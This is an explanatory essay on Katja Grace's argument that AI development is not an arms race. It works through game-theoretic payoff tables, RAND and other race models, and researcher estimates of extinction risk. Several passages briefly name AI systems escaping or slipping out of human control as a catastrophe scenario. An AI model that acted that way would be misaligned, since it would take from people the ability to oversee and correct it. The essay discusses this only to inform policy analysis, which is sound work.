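# Katja Grace's argument that AI development is not an arms race

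## What the op-ed claims, and the case for racing that it answers

Companies and governments often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as an arms race, in which each hurries to build the most capable systems because it fears what a rival would do if it got there first. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, disputes that description. In "AI Is Not an Arms Race", an op-ed that Time published on 31 May 2023, she argued that advanced AI may ruin whoever builds it, so going fast may be a mistake even for a selfish developer. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the op-ed as *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*.

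Grace has a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology. In 2014 she and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts, a research group that studies when human-level AI might arrive, how abruptly, and with what effects. The group lists game theory among her interests. Much of its work addresses more modest questions. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she gave the example of asking how fast cotton gins improved, as evidence on how often technology moves in jumps. The op-ed condenses part of a much longer essay, *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), in which Grace replied to people who thought slowing AI was hopeless or harmful, including Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

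### The case for racing

Alexander made his case in August 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post also known as *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He imagined people who worry about AI adopting the methods of climate activists and shaming AI companies into slowing down. Such a campaign would most harm the companies most capable of shame, which he then thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff took the dangers seriously. If they slowed, the lead would pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety. The choice might then be between OpenAI building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044. Government regulation would not solve this, because American rules do not bind China, and he added a third possibility, that China builds it in 2048.

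Alexander's case against the extra four or eight years depended on what the winner would do at the end. He expected OpenAI to try whatever methods existed by then for alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), even if they took extra time and money. He did not expect that of Facebook, whose chief executive had dismissed warnings about extinction as irresponsible. He also valued the lead itself, because a single team well ahead of the others could study safety at its own pace and hold a system back until it was confident, which a team with a competitor close behind could not do.

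In Grace's summary of his argument, the people who get there first determine whether the world survives, through their skill, and what the surviving world looks like, through their values.

This argument opposes slowing only the careful developers, which is narrower than arguing for speed. Alexander was willing to accept regulation that let three big companies research AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most or all human cognitive work) if they went slowly. He thought an agreement with China sounded very hard, but when AI policy specialists asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded the point. He also said that he had made up the dates. He allowed that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of alignment research might produce methods so good that even the sceptics would use them. Part of his worry was unrelated to rivals.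 AI companies fund safety teams and give them access to the latest models, and he thought a hostile campaign might end that.

How much a slowdown would reduce the American lead depends on how severe it is. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in December 2025, Alexander estimated that the American safety bills then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands would add perhaps another 1%. The United States had about ten times China's computing power, so even with those rules it could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. He accepted the race framing in that post only for the sake of argument. His estimate resolves the worry about disclosure rules and safety tests, but not the worry about a one-sided pause, because he put the American lead at only one to two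 years, and a pause of that length could eliminate it.

### Some terms from game theory

Whether AI is an arms race is partly a question about game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sets its own price, but its profit depends on both prices, so the two are in a *game*. A player's *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for that player, which here is the station's profit for the day. If cutting its price earns each station more whether or not the other cuts, then cutting is its *dominant choice*, the best move whatever the other player does. When both cut, they reach an *equilibrium*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes as an outcome in which nobody would have gained by changing only their own move.

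The stations are now in a *prisoner's dilemma* if each would have earned more had both kept their prices up. In the version in the textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, two players get $4 each if both cooperate and $2 each if neither does. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so they end up with $2 each.

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing, so each does best to match the other's choice. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and a worse one in which both hunt hares. A hunter who trusts the other to go for the stag has no reason to defect, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting even when certain that the other will cooperate.

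Grace uses "arms race" to mean a prisoner's dilemma about weapons. Each side does better by building them, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built them.

### The op-ed's argument

Grace opens the op-ed with the danger of AI, citing her own survey of AI researchers and suggesting that progress could produce superhuman artificial "people" whose goals conflict with humanity's. She then states the worry Alexander had raised, that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. To explain the assumption behind this worry, she describes the classic arms race, in which two sides spend money on weapons to beat each other in a war. Neither gains a relative advantage, so both end up poorer and no safer, but a side that stops on its own loses.

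Grace argues that in a classic arms race one party could, at least in theory, get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself." A country that builds more missiles than its enemy owns those missiles, whereas a company that builds an AI system it cannot control may gain nothing by being first and may lose everything it was trying to protect. Grace says only that this risk "can" make rushing the losing move. How high the risk must be for that to happen depends on the payoffs.

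The same point weakens Alexander's case, because a careful winner is worth having only if the care changes the result. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace said that good intentions in whoever presses the button may make almost no difference. Alexander seems to agree. In another post, Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he wrote that one would want the alignment-minded companies to win if someone had worked out how to align AI, but that nobody had, so the matter was academic. Who leads matters more when disaster is less certain, and neither remark covers the middle case, in which a careful developer doesn't know how to make AI safe but is still noticeably less likely than a careless one to cause a disaster.

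Grace next names five further factors that could change the game. The op-ed gives them a single sentence and does not say which way each one points. Most can point either way:

- How much safety does going slower buy? If an extra year of research removes a large part of the danger, a year's delay is worth a great deal. Some people think safety work is mostly useful when done just before the dangerous system arrives, in which case slowing down early gains little.
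- How much does one party's safety work reduce the risk for everyone? If a laboratory publishes a method that its rivals adopt, its caution pays off even when it loses. The rivals may of course ignore the method.
- Does coming second mean a small loss or a major disaster? This is where the case for racing has most to gain.
- How much does the danger rise when additional parties speed up? A developer who joins a sprint that was already likely to end badly adds little to the risk. If every extra sprinter adds a lot, joining is much harder to defend.
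- How do the others respond? A slowdown might reassure a rival, or it might tempt the rival to take the lead.

Grace does not develop the consequences of coming second in the op-ed, but Alexander discusses them in his post on races. He observed that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity "race", yet his descendants don't rule the world and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is similar, the runner-up will buy or steal it a little later. Second place is a disaster mainly if AI can improve itself so quickly that a lead of months becomes a lead of centuries. But alignment is also hardest in that scenario, because nobody has time to correct the system before it becomes more capable. Alexander complained that people invoke these high stakes to justify hurrying, then ignore them when discussing safety.

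This argument has limits, because AI could turn out to be something between electricity and a runaway superintelligence. Alexander noted that a brief American monopoly on nuclear weapons was enough to end a world war, and that AI might tip the balance in a badly timed one.

Grace then allows that she could be wrong about the incentives. If uncoordinated self-interest does produce an arms race, she writes, the winning move is to leave the game where possible, since people can talk, make commitments, check that others keep them, and ask governments for rules. She adds that the payoffs for a researcher or investor seeking fame and fortune may differ from the payoffs for society. Her advice to leave does not depend on her earlier claim about who wins, so an advocate of racing has to answer both. But the advice is harder to act on than the earlier claim, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each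 side gains by breaking the agreement.

### The crowd on thin ice

Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, rather than to an arms race. There are abundant riches on the far shore, and everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but that Bob might sprint anyway, so it would be better to sprint first, and more carefully than Bob would.

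The ice analogy conveys the shared danger well. A single runner endangers everyone, including those who stand still, and running slightly more carefully than Bob is a poor excuse when the ice may not hold any runner. The analogy also makes the sprinter's reasoning look as odd as Grace thinks it is.

The story assumes that the riches are abundant, so nobody in the crowd loses anything by arriving second. Advocates of racing fear that Bob will reach the shore first, keep the riches, and decide what happens to everyone who comes after. If that could happen, the person on the ice has a real reason to consider running, though whether it is good enough depends on how thin the ice is and how badly Bob would behave. The story also assumes that careful steps are safe. With AI, going slowly helps only if people use the time to learn something, and they might not learn enough.

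### Racing without a race

In a short post, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2 April 2026), Grace answers the common reply that AI laboratories are plainly racing, since they say they are and are going fast. She separates what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. Chess champions could play aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes go to whoever wins at checkers, but any of them who wanted a prize would have a badly mistaken strategy. In the same way, many people can build AI very fast even if doing so is not their best selfish move.

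Grace argues that the distinction matters because people use the importance of winning to justify moving fast even when it does great harm to others. They also use it to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, on the assumption that the rivals' incentives commit them to racing whatever anyone says. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race. If the prize is not worth having, wanting to win it does not excuse harming bystanders, and a rival who is racing by mistake might stop after realizing this.

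In Grace's new image, several cities drag wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get its horse in before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are bringing theirs in. A reader commenting on *ai as a trojan horse race*, the copy on Grace's personal blog, world spirit sock puppet, separates two meanings of "race": an arms race, and a contest won by the first to cross a finish line. The commenter thought "arms race" fitted AI better, unless AI turns out to improve itself much faster than many advocates of racing expect.

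Grace's distinction means that the fact that others are racing does not show that racing is worthwhile. But a rival with mistaken beliefs can still build a dangerous system, and in a game like the stag hunt the best move depends on what the other player will actually do, whatever the reason. Grace had already acknowledged in her 2022 essay that holding back in the hope of mutual restraint does not necessarily make sense against an opponent known to be racing by mistake, though she thought it promising in theory when combined with communication.

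Her conclusion is weaker than the op-ed's headline suggests. In the text she writes that the situation "could" be the opposite of a race and that the best individual action "could" be to move slowly. In 2022 she said it was far from obvious that AI developers are in or near an arms race, and in 2026 she wrote that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". In her 2022 essay she said she had no strong view on whether people should try to slow AI research, although her first guess was "probably". She also accepted that if the odds of destroying the world were very low, the situation would again be an ordinary arms race and building would be the better choice.

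## How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the payoffs

In her 2022 essay, Grace uses three small games to show how the chance of catastrophe changes a player's best move. The two players, Alice and Bob, each have ten units of wealth. Each can either pass or spend one unit to build the weapon or the AI.

### Three games

In the arms race, a player who builds while the other passes takes everything the other owns. Each cell below lists Alice's payoff, then Bob's.

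| Arms race | Bob passes | Bob builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice passes** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **Alice builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If Bob passes, Alice gains 9 by building (the 10 units she takes, minus the 1 she uses to build) and nothing by passing. If Bob builds, she loses 1 by building too and 10 by passing. Building is better for her either way, and the same is true for Bob, so both build and each ends up 1 unit worse off than if neither had. Grace thinks of a real arms race as this game played repeatedly.

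The "suicide race" keeps the cost of building but changes what follows. If anyone builds, everyone loses everything.

| Suicide race | Bob passes | Bob builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice passes** | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| **Alice builds** | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

Passing is now the dominant strategy. Even if Bob builds, Alice would only spend an extra unit by building too and face the same catastrophe. Grace compares making AI that is bad for its maker to eating sand, which nearly everyone avoids without a treaty because hardly anyone has a reason to do it.

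Grace acknowledges that few people are that pessimistic about AI. In her "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply.

| Safety-or-suicide race, 50% chance of catastrophe | Bob passes | Bob builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice passes** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Alice builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A lone builder spends one unit and then has an equal chance of gaining or losing ten, for an average of −1. If both build, neither can rob the other, so each spends one unit and has an equal chance of losing ten or losing nothing more, for an average of −6. Alice now does best by doing whatever Bob does, so the game is a stag hunt.

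### Where the game changes

Grace works out only the 50% case, but her rules give an answer for any chance of catastrophe, *d*. If Bob passes, building gives Alice an expected

−1 + 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 9 − 20*d*

and passing gives her 0. If Bob builds, she gets −1 − 10*d* by building as well. By passing she gets −10 whatever *d* is, since she loses her ten units either to the catastrophe or to Bob. Two thresholds follow, which she does not state in the essay:

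- Below 45%, building is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 45% and 90%, each player does best to match the other.
- Above 90%, passing is dominant.

A 45% chance of catastrophe is very high. At 20%, a lone builder still expects to come out 5 units ahead. Taken literally, these numbers support the view that AI is an arms race. But Grace warns that "all these parameters are made up", and points out that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as the research costs of building powerful AI.

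Some of the invented numbers matter much more than others. Alice loses ten units if Bob robs her and ten if everyone dies, so the game makes defeat exactly as bad as extinction. Suppose each player loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead, with everything else unchanged. The lower threshold drops from 45% to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90% because if Bob builds, Alice already faces the risk of catastrophe, and in this game she doesn't increase it by building too.

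That last assumption is doubtful, since either of two hurried projects could cause a catastrophe. If each builder adds an independent chance *d* of catastrophe, and a catastrophe still means a loss of 100, the upper threshold falls to about 9%. This leaves almost no range in which Alice should copy Bob. At a 10% risk per builder, she should pass even if she knows he is building.

The games also leave out the benefits AI could bring to everyone, which would favour building it. Players can gain from AI only at each other's expense, so if two players both build safe AI, each is worse off by the cost of building it. Anyone who expects AI to cure diseases or make the world richer will think these payoffs are too low.

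### A model in which AGI always arrives

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a model that does give both sides some benefit. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Four quantities determine the result:

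- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first against one that accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control over the AI, and instability between great powers.

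If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 0.5 chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain exceeds *c*, accelerating is dominant and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt.

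Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a slow country has a one in four chance of beating a fast one. Two countries at the baseline pace each expect 60. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, a gain of 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the added risk of catastrophe lowers each country's expected payoff by 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 70, so it has a reason to accelerate. If the added risk lowers the payoff by 30, that country expects only 50 and does better at the baseline pace. If AI turns out to be like electricity and second place is worth 80, the gain from accelerating falls to 5, so any shared loss greater than 5 makes restraint stable.

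The RAND model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI, and the countries choose only how fast to build it. Restraint means building it more slowly, whereas Grace's players can decline to build it at all. The cost *c* measures only the harm added by haste, so it is narrower than Grace's chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous at any speed could still set *c* quite low.

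The model also has no equivalent of the suicide race. However large *c* is, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too, because it bears the cost whether or not it accelerates. The model also subtracts the cost of catastrophe from the winner's prize but leaves the prize itself intact, which makes little sense if the catastrophe is extinction. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game might change if the risk grew when both countries accelerated, or if costs and rewards depended on each other.

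They also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress along the way. The example above with a shared cost of 10 is a prisoner's dilemma when played once. If each country instead commits to one pace for good, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if a country earns at least 1.1 more per round when both are slow than it would by racing ahead alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 10. This is hard to satisfy, since a country that races ahead would normally expect to earn more in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if each country threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. Then, when AGI is unlikely in any one round, restraint is stable if both countries earn more by going slowly together than by racing together.

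So the RAND model allows for both games, despite its title. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation yields the most growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. It assumes this payoff structure, which Grace disputes.

### How bad is doom compared with winning?

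*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher who credits Grace with making the point earlier, reduces the question to a single ratio. Each side can build superintelligence or pause. The payoffs are *W* for winning the race with an aligned AI, *L* for losing to a rival's aligned AI, and *D* for doom, in which the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds, both get 0.

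If the rival pauses, a builder gets *W* with probability 1 − *d* and *D* with probability *d*. Building and pausing are equally good when

*d* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

where |*D*| is the size of the loss. Below this value the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, it is at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is at 1%. The post treats nine as a fairly conservative figure, since doom means a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction.

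This is nearly the same game as Grace's. If building cost nothing in her version, her lower threshold would be 50%, which is what the formula gives when winning is as good as doom is bad. Her upper threshold would rise from 90% to 100%, so it is below 100% only because building costs something.

The formula does not include the payoff for losing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this against Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash had written that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that holds back loses everything if its rival builds in secret and succeeds. But if the rival does pause, there is nobody to lose to, so the only comparison left is between winning and doom. The fear of losing does matter to a player who doubts that the rival will pause, and how sure of the pause that player needs to be is a separate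 calculation.

The post also draws a parallel with the first atomic bomb. Some of the people working on it feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. If the chance had been high enough, an agreement not to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt. They calculated the chance before the test and found it was small. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

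A reader of the post questioned the assumption that doom outweighs winning. Doom kills everyone, but winning could mean using the resources of the whole reachable universe for one's own values, and that gain might be larger than the loss from doom. If the two are equal, the threshold goes back up to 50%. If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold rises to 75%, and nearly every published estimate of the risk then falls in the range where building is dominant. The reader first dismissed this objection on the grounds that real leaders do not reason like utilitarians, but then noted that superintelligence might let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

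The author replied that government leaders, at least, aren't thinking about life extension. The reader expected them to start around when they begin to take extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. This seems right, and it suggests that a better understanding of AI may not end the race by itself. A leader who comes to think AI is more powerful may raise *W* and |*D*| together, leaving the threshold unchanged.

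The same reader observed that a victorious rival would probably not wipe out the losers, and might share many of their values. If losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides can be better off racing than pausing when the risk of catastrophe is very low. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for winning, -2 for losing and -90 for doom. Below a risk of about 4%, both sides do better if they both race than if they both pause. From there to 10% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% they are in a stag hunt. Below about 4%, the game isn't an arms race in Grace's sense either, because neither side would want an agreement to stop.

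### What people believe about the risk

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the risk several times. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, the same as in 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that the median was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. The organisation recommends treating these figures as rough estimates.

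Respondents' estimates varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to one version of the 2023 question, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%, while the mean was 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published paper on that survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The report on AI Impacts' latest survey, from 2024, is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

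Several people who run or work at AI companies give higher numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts extinction within a decade at over 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%. Others avoid numbers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the chance "not zero". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, Grace's co-founder at AI Impacts, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control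 in the very near term.

None of the figures reaches the 45% in Grace's invented example. With the formula from the forum post, each one implies how much worse than winning doom would have to be for mutual restraint to be stable:

| Estimate | Chance | Doom must outweigh winning by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, 2023 | 5% | 19 times |
| Mean researcher, 2023 | 16.2% | about 5 times |
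| Musk, upper figure | 20% | 4 times |
| Amodei | 25% | 3 times |

In 2022 Grace put the median researcher's estimate of the risk of doom at 5–10%, and wrote that about half of the researchers surveyed were more pessimistic than she was. If her own estimate was near that median, her doubts about the arms race depend on doom being roughly ten to twenty times as bad as winning is good. Many people would readily accept that ratio, though someone who expects the winner to inherit the universe might not.

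The table also uses these estimates for *d*, the chance that building leads to catastrophe for everyone, including the builder, but they don't quite measure that. Axios notes that "doom" covers several paths, from people using AI to design biological weapons to systems that escape human control. Amodei's earlier range of 10–25%, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". If that range includes the chance that a hostile government uses AI to dominate everyone else, that part of it is a reason to race.

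The estimates also don't show how much slowing down would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might think a slower pace would cut it to 5%, or only to 24%. These beliefs give very different values of *c* in the RAND model, because *c* depends on the difference in risk between the two speeds.

The players may also disagree about the risk. Suppose Alice puts the chance of doom at 5% and Bob puts it at 25%, and both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold for each is 10%. Bob would pause if Alice did. But Alice does better by building, whatever Bob does, and Bob, knowing this, does better by building too. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Without that assumption, one confident player can start a race that the other believes is a mistake.

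## What to do when a rival is already racing

Someone can accept all three of Grace's games and still want to race. In the version with a 50% chance of catastrophe, a player whose rival is already building should build too. Many advocates of racing would prefer that nobody built dangerous AI soon, but they think somebody will.

### How likely the rival is to build

Alice usually has to guess the probability *q* that Bob will build. In the 50% game, building gives her −1 if he passes and −6 if he builds, for an average of −1 − 5*q*. Passing gives her 0 if he passes and −10 if he builds, for an average of −10*q*. The two averages are equal when *q* is 20%, so building is better for her on average even if she thinks there is only a 25% chance that Bob will build.

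Grace does not work out this threshold, but her rules imply one for any chance of catastrophe *d*. Building is better on average when

*q* > (20*d* − 9) / (10*d*)

The threshold rises with *d*. It is zero when *d* is 45%, 50% when *d* is 60%, 80% when *d* is 75%, and 100% when *d* is 90%.

The threshold is low in the 50% game partly because defeat there is as bad as extinction. If each player instead loses 100 units in a catastrophe and still loses ten in a defeat, Alice should build at a 50% risk only if she is more than 92% sure that Bob will. At a 20% risk she needs to be 65% sure, whereas with the original numbers she should build whatever he does. So anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than losing needs fairly good evidence about the rival before joining in, and the sprinter on the thin ice has only the thought that Bob might run.

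### A catastrophe that hits both sides

The finance researcher David Tan studies a race that is already under way, in which a player who waits will be beaten. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the first player to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- *V* is the value of AGI if it is safe.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
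- π is the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.
- *I* is what the leader spends on deployment.

The leader expects (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. Both expect to lose (1 − π)*D* to catastrophe, so this term disappears when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

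*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

and the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. But deployment is worth its own risk only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Suppose deployment costs 1, the follower gains nothing from AGI, AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each player loses 10 in a catastrophe. The thresholds are then 2 and 12. If AGI is worth 6, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would get zero, but each would still rather lead than follow. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe widens the region, because it raises the second threshold to 22 and leaves the first at 2. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive.

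These thresholds match the ones in Grace's game. With her numbers in Tan's formulas (ten for both the prize and the catastrophe, one for the cost of building), leading beats following when the chance of catastrophe is below 90%, and deployment is worth its own risk when that chance is below 45%. The suicide region, between 45% and 90%, is therefore the range in which Alice should copy Bob. Tan's condition for deploying corresponds to the column of Grace's table in which Bob builds.

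That condition does not compare deploying with a world in which nobody deploys. The second threshold does, but it does not affect what the players do. Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead, which rules out mutual restraint. Tan uses the same point to explain the difference from the RAND model, which describes countries that have not yet decided whether to race.

A small doubt about the rival is enough to make the size of the catastrophe matter again. If the follower's share is zero and the rival would deploy with probability *q*, deploying first is better when

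*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*) / π

With the numbers above and a rival who is 90% likely to deploy, AGI must be worth more than 3. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 instead of 10, AGI must be worth more than 12.

The cancellation also requires the rival's AGI to be exactly as safe as one's own would be today. If the rival would deploy a little later, and the extra research would raise the chance of safety from 50% to 55%, the threshold again rises from 2 to 3, or to 12 for the larger catastrophe. Tan could reply that each side, afraid of being beaten, will keep moving its deployment date earlier until waiting gains almost no time.

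The chance of catastrophe affects the decision to deploy even when the rival is certain to deploy. If π falls from 50% to 5%, the value at which players deploy rises from 2 to 20. A popular version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, therefore goes too far in claiming that states will race even if the probability of catastrophe is high. Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, will not stop the race. But such a disaster could convince both sides that AGI is less likely to be safe than they had thought, or convince each that the other has become more cautious. Either belief would make deployment less attractive.

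In Tan's model, people who fear AI may also have a reason to build it. A developer who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's gains an extra *D*(π_self − π_rival) by going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. If a developer gives itself a 50% chance of safety and its rival 40%, the premium in the example is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the developer should go first even if AGI is worth nothing to it. For such a developer, a larger catastrophe strengthens the motive to race. A developer who thinks its rival is safer has a reason to let the rival win. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

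The results also depend on second place being worth almost nothing. If the follower gets 40% of the value, the threshold in the example rises from 2 to 10. Tan suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the proceeds. That share would have to be about 45% to make the players wait until deployment is worthwhile for them jointly.

In another recent model, a larger danger can restrain a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm passes that level, both firms risk a disaster, and the risk grows as that firm moves further past it. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main type the paper studies. When it is intermediate, racing and "pacing" are both equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. These three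 ranges resemble Grace's. In this model, a firm that moves further ahead adds to a danger it continues to face, whereas Tan's game ends with a single deployment.

### Working on safety while the rival races

In her 2022 essay, Grace reconstructs conversations with friends who argue for racing an opponent who won't stop. She tells them that nobody has a reason to race if winning would kill both sides. They reply that there is some hope of surviving, that the other side will build AI anyway, and that the future would go a bit better if their own side won. She suggests working on safety research instead, since that would help whoever wins. They answer that the other side might ignore the research, and that its values are probably worse.

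Grace doubts that it matters much whose values win, because almost any humans with vast intelligence to help them might create a similarly good future. Her friends reply that a foolish winner might not take the time to think its values through, and could cause a "lock-in" that fixes its current values in place for a very long time. If both sides would do that, they argue, their own side's half-considered values might still be better.

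The result was a spreadsheet with two models. In the first, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. More work on capabilities raises a player's chance of building AGI first. Each player's safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The outcome depends on who wins and whether the AGI is aligned. In the second model, the players choose a speed instead, and the amount of alignment work is fixed in advance.

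Grace describes one case in the first model that sounds like a clear reason to race:

- Unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of leading to the lock-in of something mediocre.
- A mediocre future is worth 5% as much as utopia, or minus 5% if it is a bad one. You would always choose the good kind, but your opponent has a 5% chance of choosing the bad kind.
- With aligned AGI you always reach the best outcome. Your opponent has a 5% chance of ending up with the bad mediocre one.
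- Your opponent puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety.
- If you do the same, you have a 50% chance of winning. If you put everything into safety, you have no chance.
- Half of your safety work carries over to your opponent.

She reports that your best choice is still to put everything into safety. The essay gives the inputs without the totals, so checking this requires a reconstruction. Count utopia as 1 and doom as 0, and assume that the other 86% of unaligned cases turn out as well as utopia. The essay does not specify that last value. The possible victories are then worth:

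| | You win | Your opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI is unaligned** | 0.8635 | 0.8632 |
| **AGI is aligned** | 1 | 0.9475 |

If you race, neither side does any safety work and each has an even chance of winning, so your expected value is about 0.863. If you put everything into safety, your opponent certainly wins, but there is a 50% chance that the AGI is aligned. This raises your expected value to about 0.905, so the reconstruction matches Grace's answer.

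Most of this result comes from the top row. An unaligned victory is worth almost exactly the same to you whether you or your opponent wins, so losing leaves you only slightly worse off. Even if only 1% of your safety work carried over, you would do better not to race.

Her friends would object to this assumption. If you value what happens after your opponent wins at less than about 91% of the figures above, racing becomes the better choice. If you value it at half, racing gives 0.648 and safety gives 0.453.

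A higher risk of doom lowers this break-even point. The next table shows how much a rival's victory must be worth, as a fraction of yours, for safety work to be the better choice. The other assumptions stay the same, and any increase in the probability of doom is subtracted from the probability that unaligned AI turns out well.

| Chance that unaligned AGI causes doom | Half of safety work carries over | A tenth carries over |
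|---|---|---|
| 7% | 91% | 98% |
| 20% | 77% | 95% |
| 50% | 46% | 81% |

Someone who thinks a rival's victory is worth half as much as their own should therefore work on safety in only one of the six cases, when the risk of doom is high and the rival uses the research. The right-hand column also covers research that reaches the rival but doesn't work very well, since Grace's example assumes that full investment in safety guarantees that AGI is aligned. Grace thinks her models are probably not very good, and claims only that the answer depends on many uncertain inputs. The reconstruction supports that claim, but it also shows that the example is persuasive mainly to people who don't much mind who wins.

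Her reply does identify a role for the follower that Tan leaves out, which is making the leader's AGI safer while it waits. If the follower can do this, following is less dangerous than leading, and the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when comparing the two.

### Progress stored up for later

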